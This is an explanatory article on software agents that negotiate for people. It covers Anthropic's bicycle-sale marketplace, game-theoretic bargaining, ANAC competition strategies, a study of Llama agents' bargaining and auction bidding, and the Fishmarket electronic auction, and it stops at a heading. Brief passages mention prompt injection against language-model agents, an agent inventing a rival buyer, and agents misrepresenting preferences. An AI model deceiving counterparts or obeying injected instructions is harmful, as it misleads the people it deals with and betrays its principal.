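# Agreement technologies: software agents that negotiate for people, and how to govern them

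## Software agents that make agreements for people

Agreement technologies are computer systems in which software agents negotiate with one another, usually on behalf of people, and reach agreements that those people should then keep. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace where software agents negotiated for its staff. An AI model first interviewed the participants about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reproduces the messages that sold one employee's folding bicycle, which was about ten years old and needed repair. After the interviews, neither the seller nor the buyer took part. The seller's agent suggested about $75. The buyer's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55, the seller's agent proposed $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

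Both programs were software agents. A software agent pursues goals someone has set for it and chooses its own actions without asking for approval of each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the agent or person on the other side of the negotiation is its counterpart.

The protocol of a negotiation is the set of public rules that fix who may make which move and when a deal is closed. A strategy is an agent's private method for choosing among the moves the protocol allows. In the bicycle market, the software called on agents at random, and an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn. Anthropic prescribed no other bargaining procedure, so the rest was left to the agents' strategies. For example, the seller's agent opened at $75 and then split the difference.

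Anthropic also ran the market with a smaller model representing some of the employees. With that model as the seller's agent, the same bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38. One pair of sales is weak evidence, since a language model can bargain differently each time it runs. Still, $27 is a large loss on a $65 bicycle, and a seller who saw only the $38 sale could not know about the other one.

### Where the idea came from

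The term "agreement technologies" is older than today's language models. Ossowski, who edited the 2013 book *Agreement Technologies*, credits the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge with introducing it in conversations at a 2004 conference. Nick Jennings, then at Southampton University, used it as the title of a keynote talk the next year, and the usual definition comes from the talk's abstract. *Agreement technologies* (Jennings, 2005) describes systems "in which autonomous software agents negotiate with one another" to reach mutually acceptable agreements. Jennings thought such systems were fast becoming commonplace in peer-to-peer networks and grid computing. He said designers had to work out both the mechanisms by which agents reach agreements and the strategies they follow.

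A mechanism is a protocol designed so that agents that each serve their own principal still produce a result the designer wants. When Jennings returned to the topic in *Agreement Technologies* (2007), computational mechanism design was the main subject. The right rules can remove the advantage of strategic reasoning. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a bidder who knows what the item is worth to them gains nothing by bidding any other amount. Haggling, by contrast, leaves room for strategic reasoning, and under such protocols the agent that reasons better gets the larger reward, as Jennings, Parsons and colleagues point out in *Automated Negotiation*.

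Programs assigned work by negotiation well before 2005. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) specified a procedure in which one computer broadcast a task, idle computers replied with bids, and the first computer awarded the contract to the bidder it rated most suitable. All the computers belonged to one problem-solving system and shared a message language, so the bidding served to find the machine best placed to do the task.

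A system like that has a single designer, who can build cooperation into every agent. Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities*, contrast it with an open multi-agent system, where agents built by different parties with different interests can join and leave unpredictably. The designer of an open system cannot assume that the agents will cooperate, and cannot decide in advance how they will fit together. Programmers and project leaders usually agree on the connections between software components before the program runs. In an open system, a component may have to work with another that its programmer never knew existed, so the two programs have to reach an agreement themselves while they are running.

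The European research programme that shaped the field started from that premise. COST, a European body that funds research networks, supported the programme from 2008 to 2012, and about 200 researchers from 25 European countries took part. COST's published description of the programme includes a point that is not in Jennings's abstract: an agent may choose whether to fulfil an agreement, and should fulfil it when its standing agreements oblige it to. A system therefore has to treat making an agreement and keeping it as separate events, and provide for both.

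Ossowski, Sierra and Botti (2013), in the opening chapter of the programme's book, called for a normative model, which sets the "rules of the game" that agents and their interactions must follow, and an interaction model, which covers how agents establish agreements and then carry them out. *Agreement Computing*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, compared the idea to type-checking, in which a programming language rejects, for example, a word where a procedure needs a number. The paper proposed a similar check during the interaction itself, to establish whether what two programs are doing satisfies what they agreed.

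The programme divided the work into five areas, which Carles Sierra had helped to define in 2007:

- Research on shared meaning, or semantics, matches the vocabularies of different agents, so that "good condition" in one agent's listing means the same to the agent reading it.
- Norms are rules stating what an agent must, may or must not do, with a consequence for breaking them, and they narrow the range of deals that count as valid.
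- Organisations give agents roles, with goals, powers and relations of authority attached, much as an auction house separates the auctioneer from the bidders.
- Argumentation and negotiation supply the methods by which agents settle on one deal out of all those that the rules permit.
- Trust research turns the record of past agreements, kept and broken, into a judgement about whom to deal with next.

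Ossowski and his co-authors drew the five as a tower, with shared meaning at the bottom and trust at the top. Each level relies on those beneath it, but results from higher levels can also inform lower ones. For example, norms are meant to prevent bad conduct and trust responds to it afterwards, so if trust scores in a market keep falling, that is a reason to rewrite its norms.

### What counts as a good deal

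Jennings and colleagues describe negotiation as a search through a space of possible agreements, with a dimension for each issue, such as price or delivery date. Each agent will accept the deals in some region of that space, and the search succeeds when the agents find a deal acceptable to every party whose consent is needed. To guide the search, an agent must be able to rate each deal by its utility, a number that measures how much the agent's principal values the deal.

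Suppose the bicycle's seller would rather keep it than take less than $40, and the buyer would rather go without than pay more than $80. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. The prices from $40 to $80 form the zone of possible agreement. If the seller's limit were $90, there would be no such zone, and no skill in bargaining could produce a deal that both should accept.

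Now add a second issue. The seller could repair the latch before handing the bicycle over, at a cost of $10 in parts and trouble, and the repair would make the bicycle worth $20 more to the buyer. For a repaired bicycle the limits are then $50 and $100. If utility simply counts the dollars by which a deal beats walking away, some of the possible outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | Seller's utility | Buyer's utility | Product |
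|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $35, unrepaired | −5 | 45 | (seller refuses) |
| $65, unrepaired | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| $75, repaired | 25 | 25 | 625 |
| $80, repaired | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| $90, repaired | 40 | 10 | 400 |

Selling the bicycle unrepaired for $65 leaves both sides better off than no deal, but both would do better if it were repaired and sold for $80. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The three repaired sales are Pareto-efficient, and the $65 sale is not. If price were the only issue, every price in the zone would be Pareto-efficient, because each dollar one side gained would come from the other. A deal in the zone can be inefficient only when there is something besides price to negotiate, such as the repair, which two agents that haggle over price alone will never find.

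Pareto efficiency does not settle which of the repaired sales to choose. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950. For each deal, take what each side gains over having no deal, and multiply the two gains:

(seller's utility − seller's utility with no deal) × (buyer's utility − buyer's utility with no deal)

The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that makes this product largest, which in the table is the repaired bicycle at $75. Multiplying the gains favours the balanced split, whereas adding them would not separate the repaired sales, which all total 50. Multiplying also avoids the need to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. If the buyer's utilities were measured on a scale twice as large, every product would double and the ranking would stay the same.

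Nash proved that only his rule meets four conditions at once, assuming that the parties can also choose any mixture of two outcomes, for instance by tossing a coin between them. First, the result must be Pareto-efficient. Second, two parties in identical positions must get the same. Third, changing the units or the zero point of either side's utility must make no difference. Fourth, removing deals that the rule did not pick must not change the result. Critics have most often disputed the last condition, since a deal that nobody chooses can still affect what seems a fair compromise.

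Anyone who can see both columns of the table can quickly find the $75 deal, but a negotiating agent normally sees only its own column. Jennings and colleagues note that game-theoretic models of negotiation often assume agents with unlimited computing power and full information about both sides' options, which real applications seldom provide. The agent has to infer the other column from its counterpart's replies. It learns almost nothing from a bare refusal, not even which way to change its offer. It learns more from a counter-offer or a critique, such as "the price is fine, but the delivery date is too late". Arguments, such as the remark about worn tyres, can help even more because they can change what the counterpart is willing to accept.

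However, an agent that reveals its limit can get a worse deal. A seller's agent that discloses it will accept $40 can expect an offer of $41. Much of the skill in writing a negotiating program is in deciding how fast it should concede given this risk. The Nash solution is mainly a benchmark that researchers who know both sides' utilities can compare with the result.

### From message codes to ordinary language

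For most of the field's history, an agent could negotiate only with counterparts that shared its formal language. The best-known such languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, drew on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who had argued that people perform acts by speaking, such as promising, warning or requesting. Each message therefore carried a label naming the act it performed. The agents also needed a common ontology, an explicit list of the things a message could mention and how they relate. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares the old and new approaches using the example of a buyer's agent that needs the price of item 66A. In the formal version, the agent sends a structured message labelled "request". An agent driven by a large language model can write a sentence asking for the price, and a language model at the other end will infer that the sentence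 is a request.

This removed an obstacle that had stalled the older research. In 2011 Sierra and colleagues could not point to a scalable way for programs to reconcile their ontologies, which were too large and too numerous for people to match by hand. In the bicycle sale, nobody had to define "needs a little TLC" for either agent. Agents from different makers can now at least start talking, but ordinary language is ambiguous, so two agents may each record a different deal under the same words.

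Agents built on language models are less predictable than hand-written ones. The developer of a hand-written agent could read its rules and work out how it would respond to a given offer. A language model's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, and Bădică and colleagues call it a black box that may give different answers to the same prompt. Free text also gives attackers more places to hide an attack. In prompt injection, the best-known kind, an attacker plants text in a message or listing that makes a language-model agent follow the attacker's instructions.

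Some opacity existed before language models. Sierra and colleagues had already described the agents in an open system as black boxes to each other, whose behaviour outsiders can observe but not fully analyse, and which may break an agreement when they gain from doing so. Language models have made a principal's own agent as hard to understand as the counterpart's, whose code the principal could never read.

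Researchers disagree about how much of the older research still applies. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) argues that much of the talk of "agentic AI" renames old concepts and overlooks decades of results. Botti, who co-wrote the founding papers of the European programme, wants developers to build the existing work on negotiation, norms, trust and reputation into language-model agents. Bădică and colleagues also worry that older research is being neglected, but they regard conversation between language models as something new, with failures that nobody has fully mapped.

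Botti's case looks strongest for tools that don't depend on an agent's internal workings. A market can reject invalid bids whether a formula or a language model produced them. A trust score also works without access to the agent's program, although it loses much of its value if the operator replaces the model behind the agent overnight. Any assurance that came from reading the agent's own program does not carry over to agents that run on language models.

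Three questions therefore apply to both old and new systems, and the following cases give evidence on each. Does the agent bargain well, getting its principal a good share without either side missing a better deal? Can the parties trust it to keep its agreements and to take instructions only from its own principal? Who is responsible if it sells a $65 bicycle for $6.50?

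## How a bargaining program works: the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) is a tournament in which researchers' programs bargain with one another. Groups at Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University started it in 2010, and it has run every year since. Nick Jennings, whose 2005 talk supplied the usual definition of agreement technologies, helped organise the 2012 edition, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiating Agent Competition 2012* (2012). The first edition had seven participants, and by 2025 the total had passed 850, as Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) report in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. The entrants' code is public, so the competition is a good place to see how a bargaining program reaches its decisions.

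The agents follow the alternating-offers protocol. One agent makes an opening offer. The other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or leaves, and they take turns until they reach a deal, one of them leaves, or time runs out.

Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013) analysed the 2011 competition in detail in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*. Eighteen teams each entered an agent and a scenario to negotiate over. The smallest scenario in the final, Nice or Die, had three possible deals. Both sides could get a utility of 0.3, or either side could get 1 and leave the other with 0.16. In the largest, an electricity distributor and a big customer negotiated how much the customer would cut its consumption in each of eight periods of the day. With five possible cuts per period, there were 5⁸ = 390,625 possible deals.

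The utility of a deal was a weighted sum between 0 and 1. A camera buyer's agent might give the lens a weight of 0.4 and the bag 0.05, multiply each weight by a score for the particular lens or bag in the deal, and add the results. The organisers gave each agent its own utility function, so agents did not have to learn what a user wants. Both agents had the list of possible deals, but neither was given the other's weights or scores, or even told which lens the other preferred.

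Each session lasted at most three minutes. In some scenarios, deals lost value over time. The utility of a deal struck at time t was multiplied by dᵗ, where t ran from 0 at the start of the session to 1 at the deadline. In a laptop-buying scenario, d was 0.424, so a deal was worth less than half as much at the deadline as at the start. An agent's score was its average utility over all its sessions. A session without a deal counted as zero for both sides. Agents could not store anything between sessions, so they could not use what they had learned about an opponent in an earlier session.

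### What perfectly rational bargainers would do

The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out in 1982 how two fully rational parties would behave under alternating offers. Suppose a buyer will pay at most 180 for an item and a seller will accept no less than 140, so a deal creates 40 to divide. Each round of delay reduces each side's gain by a tenth.

A party that refuses an offer makes the next offer one round later. A proposer who takes a share x of the 40 must therefore leave the other side at least the 0.9x it could get by waiting. Setting 1 − x equal to 0.9x gives x = 1/1.9, or about 53%. A seller who goes first asks for about 161, a buyer who goes first offers about 159, and the other side accepts at once.

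Delay can also cost the two sides different amounts. If δ is the fraction of its gain that a party keeps after one round of delay, the first proposer's share is:

(1 − other side's δ) / (1 − own δ × other side's δ)

If the seller lost only 5% a round by waiting and the buyer still lost 10%, a seller who went first would get 69% of the 40, for a price near 168. In this model, a side gets a better price by being more patient. Rubinstein proved that the solution is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by abandoning at any point in the negotiation. When both sides are equally patient and lose almost nothing by waiting, the price approaches 160, which is also the Nash bargaining solution here.

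An ANAC agent cannot do this calculation. To find the smallest offer the seller will accept, the buyer has to know the seller's limit and how much the seller loses by waiting, but the competition hides the limit and everything else about the other side's preferences. Rubinstein's model also has no deadline, whereas ANAC sessions do. In four of the eight final scenarios of 2011, a deal kept its full value until the deadline and was worth nothing after it. If both sides knew which offer would be the last, whoever made it could demand nearly the whole 40. In 2011 nobody could know this, because the number of offers depended on how long each program took to compute its replies.

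Entrants mostly use rules of thumb that they refine by experiment. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) describes most of the agents in the competition, including the winners, as rule-based. A rule-based agent usually has a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance strategy. In the guidelines in *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), ANAC asks teams to describe their agents under those headings.

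### Deciding what to offer

The classic bidding rule comes from a 1998 paper by Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nick Jennings. It makes an agent's offer depend on the share of the time that has gone:

offer at time t = opening price + t^(1/β) × (limit − opening price)

The agent offers its opening price at t = 0 and its limit at t = 1. The number β determines how its offers move from one to the other. With β = 1 the agent concedes at a steady rate. With β below 1 it concedes little until near the end of the session. Negotiators call this style Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and sticking to it. With β above 1 the agent makes most of its concessions early, and researchers call it a Conceder.

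Suppose the buyer with the limit of 180 opens at 100, and the seller with the limit of 140 opens at 220. Each can concede 80. If both concede linearly, the buyer's offer is 100 + 80t and the seller's is 220 − 80t. The offers meet when t = 0.75, at a price of 160. If the seller instead uses β = 0.5, its offer becomes 220 − 80t². The offers then meet when t² + t = 1.5, which gives t ≈ 0.82 and a price near 166. The buyer pays about 6 more because the seller conceded later.

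| Buyer's β | Seller's β | Share of time gone when offers meet | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 160 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 82% | 166 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 90% | 172 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 94% | 160 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 97% | 160 |

Against a steady conceder, the seller does better the longer it holds out. The buyer has the same incentive, but if both hold out, the price returns to 160, so neither gains and they agree much closer to the deadline. In a three-minute session, two agents with β = 0.1 would meet about five seconds before the end. If slow computation forces them to send their last offers with nine seconds left, the buyer offers 148 and the seller asks for 172. The session then ends without a deal, although both would have accepted any price from 140 to 180.

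*Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) reports tournament results that suggest how much an agent loses by refusing to concede. An agent that never moved from its own favourite deal reached agreement in 49.6% of its sessions and had an average utility of 0.496, so it got practically everything when the other side gave in and nothing the rest of the time. A conceding agent got much less per deal, but it reached agreement in 96.4% of its sessions and averaged 0.577.

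When there are several issues, the agent applies the same rule to utility instead of price. It starts by demanding deals worth close to 1 and lowers the target as time passes. Unlike in a negotiation over price alone, it must also choose which deal to offer at a given target, because hundreds of deals may be worth about 0.85 to the agent, and their value to its counterpart can vary widely.

### Working out what the other side wants

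The opponent model is the part of the program that estimates the counterpart's utility function, using only the counterpart's behaviour, chiefly its offers. A sensible agent gives way first on the issues that matter least to it, so an issue that the counterpart keeps fixed from one offer to the next probably carries a large weight. Within each issue, the value the counterpart asks for most often is probably the one it prefers.

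Suppose that a camera seller's agent has received ten offers from a buyer. All ten ask for the same lens, but the tripod changes seven times. The agent can infer that the lens has a large weight for the buyer and the tripod a small one. It should then propose a deal that includes that lens, chosen from all the deals worth 0.85 to the seller. These deals are all equally good for the seller, but the buyer is more likely to accept one with the lens. Two agents can find a Pareto-efficient deal in this way.

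HardHeaded, a Delft entry in 2011, counted how often each value appeared in the counterpart's offers. Among bids that were about equally good for itself, it sent the one that its model scored highest for the other side. BRAMAgent, from Ben-Gurion University, kept a similar count over only the ten most recent offers. For its first ten turns, it repeated the deal that was best for itself while it gathered the data. IAMhaggler2011, from Southampton, instead used a statistical method called Gaussian process regression to predict the counterpart's future offers and when waiting would stop being worthwhile.

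Inferences from a counterpart's behaviour can be wrong if that behaviour is misleading, and the 2026 edition made this the main challenge. Its rulebook gives the example of Anna and Bart, who are dividing apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and Bart's favourite is bananas. If Anna pretends that bananas are her favourite too, she can present giving them up as a concession and ask for all the apples and cherries in return. Anna then gets her top two fruits, while Bart thinks he has won the one they both wanted.

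ANAC scored agents on both the deals they reached and how well they modelled each other. An agent first earned its advantage, which was its gain from the deal (the deal's utility minus the agent's reservation value) divided by the largest gain possible. The two agents then split one extra point in proportion to how accurately each had modelled the other's preferences. Ignoring ties, accuracy was the share of all pairs of deals that an agent's model ranked in the same order as the counterpart did. If agent A ranked 90% of the pairs correctly and agent B ranked 60%, A received 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 of the point. An agent could raise its share by modelling its counterpart more accurately or by making its own preferences harder to model. The extra point was worth as much as a perfect deal, so entrants had a stronger reason to hide their preferences than the deal alone would have given them.

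### Deciding when to accept

The simplest acceptance rule is to accept any offer at least as good as the agent's own next bid. If the seller's agent is about to ask for 165 and the buyer offers 166, it should accept, because refusing would mean asking for less than it has just been offered. The rule needs no model of the counterpart. It ties acceptance to the concession curve, so an agent that lowers its demands slowly is also slow to accept offers.

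Near the deadline this can prevent a deal, because, as *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* points out, one of the two parties has to accept before time runs out. Some of the 2011 finalists therefore used a separate rule for the last seconds. BRAMAgent demanded 93% of its maximum utility in the first minute, then 85%, then 70%, and in the final five seconds it would accept 20%. AgentK2, from the Nagoya Institute of Technology, used the average and spread of past offers to estimate how likely a better one was, and accepted or refused accordingly.

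ValueModelAgent, from Bar-Ilan, had a fixed floor instead, rejecting any deal worth less than 0.7. In Nice or Die the balanced deal was worth 0.3 to each side, so the agent could not accept it. It averaged 0.137 in that scenario and 0.037 in the electricity scenario, where the two sides' interests also clashed sharply. It came third in the qualifying round but last in the final, despite having the best score in the grocery scenario.

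### Which strategies win, and against whom

HardHeaded won the 2011 final with an average utility of 0.749, just ahead of Gahboninho, from Bar-Ilan, with 0.740. The third-place agent scored 0.686. HardHeaded had the top score in only three of the eight scenarios, but it still scored well in the ones with strong conflict, where other agents' scores fell sharply.

Baarslag and colleagues measured how far each finalist conceded, on a scale from 0 for an agent that never moves to 1 for an agent that offers the other side's favourite deal. Against a program that conceded steadily, HardHeaded conceded only 0.04, less than any other finalist. Across all the agents tested, the amount conceded to this program accounted for 86% of the variation in utility, and agents that conceded less did better. Against a program that never conceded, agents that conceded more tended to do slightly better, but the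 amount conceded accounted for only 20% of the variation. An agent facing such a program must choose between a bad deal and no deal, and in a tournament, accepting the bad deal also gives a rival a high score.

Gahboninho tested its opponent by conceding a little in its first few bids and tracking the response. If the opponent seemed to be adapting or giving way, it conceded almost nothing further, but if the opponent stayed firm, it conceded more to avoid a breakdown. This strategy came first in the qualifying round, scoring 0.756 to HardHeaded's 0.708, but lost the final. Between the two rounds, the ten weakest agents were eliminated and the teams had two weeks to revise their programs. The final also used different scenarios.

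To judge the strategies independently of the particular field of entrants, the researchers asked what would happen if entrants could switch strategies whenever switching raised their score. They considered tournaments of eight agents, each using one of the top three strategies. From 92% of the possible mixtures, a series of profitable switches ended with all eight agents using Gahboninho. The remaining 8% ended with six agents using HardHeaded and two using IAMhaggler2011.

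The scores for each pairing show why. Two copies of Gahboninho scored 0.713 each when they met, while two copies of HardHeaded scored only 0.576. In a field of Gahboninhos, an agent that switched to HardHeaded would drop slightly, to 0.706. In a field of HardHeadeds, an agent that switched to IAMhaggler2011, which yields more, would rise to 0.611. HardHeaded depends on opponents that yield more than it does, so its advantage shrinks as others copy it. Since a successful program is likely to spread in a real market, Gahboninho looks like the better choice of the two there, despite coming second.

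Later editions have produced similar reversals. *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports that an agent called DoNA came second in 2014 but lost to every other agent tested in a second experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios. In 2025, UFunAtAgent ranked eleventh of the twelve finalists on its qualifying score but came third in the final, according to ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025). The organisers' Default Agent came second in a practice run with five entrants in May 2026, according to SCML's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026), but was fortieth and last on the season's closing leaderboard in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026). The scores are hard to compare because the scoring may have changed between the two, but the Default Agent certainly faced different programs.

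In the May run, a Boulware agent came first with a mean score of 5,075, but it scored zero in at least a quarter of its sessions. The Default Agent averaged 4,862 and never scored below 446. A company that negotiates thousands of small contracts might prefer the Boulware agent for its higher average, but a person selling one house would have good reason to prefer the Default Agent.

The 2025 edition made the main league harder by having one agent negotiate with several others in sequence, where its payoff depended on the whole set of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter bargained with several employers and kept only the best offer. In another, a buyer wanted ten units of a product and had to decide how many to buy from each seller. The number of combined outcomes grows exponentially, and running out of memory was the entrants' biggest difficulty.

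Two agents tied for first place. RUFL, by Garrett Seo of Rutgers University, built a tree of possible future deals, estimated the probability of each and stopped at a fixed depth to save time. SAC Agent, by Hossein Savari of the University of Tehran, ignored future deals. It used a time-dependent concession curve, a version of the Faratin rule published 27 years earlier. A program trained by reinforcement learning, a method that improves behaviour through trial and reward, chose the concession rate.

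ANAC's second competition, the Supply Chain Management League (SCML), simulates factories that negotiate with many suppliers and customers at once and pay penalties if they fail to deliver. Its 2025 winners, like the previous year's, relied on simple rules suited to the simulation and did little modelling of their counterparts. The winner of the harder track, for instance, based its minimum prices on its expected production and storage costs. Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that in volatile markets, controlling costs often works better than complex opponent modelling. That seems plausible, since an agent needs many offers to build a model of one counterpart, and a factory in a dozen negotiations may have little time to use it.

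### Giving reasons as well as offers

The agents described so far exchange only offers. Each agent's utility function is fixed before the session starts, and the negotiation only determines which deal the two reach. Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2004), in *Argumentation-based negotiation*, describe methods in which agents also exchange reasons. They define an argument as a piece of information that may justify an agent's own position or influence its counterpart's.

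They argue against bare offers because people often enter negotiations with incomplete or mistaken preferences. A buyer may insist on a certain make of car because she believes it is the safest. If she is wrong, an agent that maximises her stated utility will get her the wrong car. A safety report could correct her belief, but no sequence of prices can.

Giving reasons can also shorten the search for a deal, because the other side learns little from a bare refusal. In a dispute that Rahwan and colleagues describe, a union's agent rejects a pension plan when its real concern is working hours. Unless the agent explains this, the two sides will keep exchanging pension plans. An explanation may also add an issue to the negotiation. A manager who cannot afford a raise might offer an employee shorter hours instead, and the two would then be bargaining over both pay and hours.

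Besides explanations, Jennings and colleagues list threats, rewards and appeals, where an appeal gives a reason to prefer one option to another. A car salesman can improve the offer by throwing in a stereo. He can also change how the buyer values the same car, by pointing out a security feature the buyer had not considered or by persuading the buyer that security matters more than speed.

Letting a program update its utility function when it receives a good argument is powerful but dangerous. The program needs some way to tell good arguments from bad ones, because the counterpart profits from false ones. An agent that ignores arguments avoids this risk but learns nothing from them. Designers of the older systems had to write both the formal language in which agents could argue and the rules for judging arguments, and Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting models are usually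 more complex than those in which agents exchange only offers.

Language models have made the first half of that work much easier, but judging the arguments remains difficult. ANAC now has a human-agent league for this kind of bargaining, in which programs and people take turns making offers accompanied by text. ANAC (2026) has announced another league for 2027, in which a program and a person will form one team against a third party.

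### Language-model agents against the classical standards

In August 2026, two Oxford researchers published *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, a test of whether language-model agents bargain as classical theory says rational agents should (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026). Albayaydh and Zhao point out that new standards such as Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers exchange messages and tasks, leave open whether the resulting deals are any good. Other researchers have tested language models' bargaining style on a larger scale, but Albayaydh and Zhao chose tasks for which the best outcome is known exactly.

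In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first agent gets two points for each unit of A and one for each unit of B, and the second agent has the opposite values. If each takes all of what it values more, they earn 400 points together. Agents that settle on an even split because it sounds fair earn only 300, an efficiency of 75%.

Pairs of agents running the same model, either Meta's Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 4 Scout, played under three conditions, with 30 trials of each. In the first, they talked without a formal protocol. In the second, they had to use an alternating-offers protocol with set message types. In the third, a program between them also checked every message against the protocol's rules before passing it on.

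| Model | Condition | Trials with a deal | Mean efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol and checking | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
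| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol and checking | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

The design called for variants of the task with different numbers, so 75% is only a rough benchmark for an even split. Both models still came close to that figure when they talked freely. The protocol helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades but had almost no effect on the smaller model's efficiency.

The protocol's effect on the number of deals is smaller than it appears in the table. A program searched the free conversations for signs of agreement, and an early version had found deals in only 70% of the smaller model's trials. After fixing the program, Albayaydh and Zhao read the three remaining failures themselves. In two, the agents had agreed, which puts the true rate near 97%. In the third, an agent had added the word "accept" to its own counter-offer. A hand-written ANAC agent could hardly make that mistake, because accepting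 and offering are separate moves in its protocol.

The second task was a sealed-bid Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Three agents valued the item at amounts such as 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the agent with the highest value won all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was always exactly 90, while the smaller model's was exactly 90 only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100.

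Albayaydh and Zhao regard this as their most striking result, because checking only who won would have missed it. The wrong bids did no harm here, since all of them were above the next bidder's value of 65. But against a rival who bid 80, a bid of 75 would lose an item that was worth buying, and against a rival who bid 95, a bid of 100 would win it at a loss. The theorem that honest bidding is the best policy in a Vickrey auction still holds, but the smaller model did not reliably follow that policy. A company that replaces the model behind its agent may therefore change how the agent bids, even though the auction's rules stay the same and its results show no difference for a while.

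A third task, in which three agents had to divide five jobs, produced one agreement in 24 attempts before the researchers ran out of model calls. A coding error had given the agents the same instructions under every condition, so this failure is weak evidence about bargaining. The first two tasks are also limited, because Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Llama 4 Scout (2025) are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. No trial paired two different models, which is the normal situation in an open system.

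The message checker is the part of the work most likely to remain useful after these models are replaced. It rejects a message that breaks a firm rule, such as an offer that arrives after the deadline, and returns it to the sender for correction. If an agent makes an offer that is worse for itself than its previous one, the checker passes it on with a note, since this could be a deliberate concession or a mistake. Checking nearly halved the spread of the smaller model's results. For Llama 4 Scout the spread fell only from 0.066 to 0.058, a difference that chance could easily produce in 30 trials, and average efficiency did not improve. The checker can also enforce only rules written as precise conditions, so it lets through an otherwise valid offer in which a seller's agent invents a rival buyer.

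## Markets with rules enforced by software: the electronic fish market

The message checker in Albayaydh and Zhao's experiment enforced one protocol between two agents. An electronic institution is a software environment that enforces rules on every agent in a whole market. The rules set the roles agents can take and the messages each role may send at each point. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) near Barcelona built an early one in the 1990s, modelled on the fish auction in Blanes, the Catalan port where the institute once had its offices.

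*Agent Mediated Auctions* (Noriega, 1999) describes both the fish hall and its software counterpart, Fishmarket. Noriega worked out the theory with Carles Sierra and others, and Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar and Francisco Martín did most of the programming.

### A fish auction with one button

Nearly 70 boats sold their catch in the Blanes hall, in two sessions a day run by the fishermen's guild. Staff weighed each box and tagged it with its species and a quality grade. Morning sessions ran by voice. In the afternoon the auctioneer started a clock that showed a price, usually 20% above the last price paid for the same kind of fish. The price fell quickly until a buyer pressed a button on an infrared handset to claim the lot at the displayed price. If two buyers pressed within the same one-second step, the auctioneer offered the lot again at 20% more.

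The handset had a single button, so buyers could not use it to haggle or name their own price. It also stopped working when a buyer ran out of credit. A buyer with a credit line of 500,000 pesetas who had spent 450,000 could still buy a lot for up to 50,000.

### One lot through the software version

Fishmarket divides the market into scenes. A scene is a conversation between agents in particular roles, with its own protocol. Besides buyers and sellers, the market has staff roles: a boss, an auctioneer, and an admitter and a manager for each side. Buyers and sellers talk only to the staff.

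Each protocol is a finite-state machine, a list of states with the messages that lead from one state to the next. After the auctioneer has called a price, for example, a buyer can bid or stay silent, but it cannot leave the room or ask for more credit until the round is over. If an agent sends a message that the current state does not allow, the message has no effect.

Suppose a seller's agent registers a box of prawns with a starting price of 60 and a reserve price of 30. The seller admitter adds the box to the catalogue. A buyer's agent enters through a separate scene, where the buyer admitter turns away anyone the market has expelled. Once admitted, the buyer's agent opens a credit line with the buyer manager.

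The auctioneer offers the prawns at 60, waits for a fixed interval, offers them at 59, and carries on down. If the price reached 30 without a bid, the auctioneer would withdraw the box. At 42 a single buyer bids, and the auctioneer asks the buyer manager whether that buyer can pay. What happens next depends on the buyer's credit. With a fine of a quarter of the price (10.50) and the Blanes increase of 20% for a repeated round, the possibilities are:

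| Buyer's credit | Result of the check | Credit afterwards | The prawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Sale at 42 | 8 | Sold |
| 30 | Fine of 10.50 | 19.50 | Offered again at 50.40 |
| 8 | Expulsion, and the house keeps the remaining credit | 0 | Offered again at 50.40 |

After a sale, the seller's agent visits the seller manager and receives 41.16, which is the price less a 2% commission like the one at Blanes. The buyer's agent settles with the buyer manager, who hands over the purchase and the unspent credit. Neither agent can leave the market before settling. IIIA-CSIC's *The Virtual FM* describes a display that let people follow all this and turned a buyer's icon red for a penalty and yellow for a tie.

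Fishmarket added a new rule that picks one of the tied bidders at random after a set number of ties on a lot. Without it, two copies of the same program might bid at the same instant every time, and each tie would push the price up again without end.

### Governors

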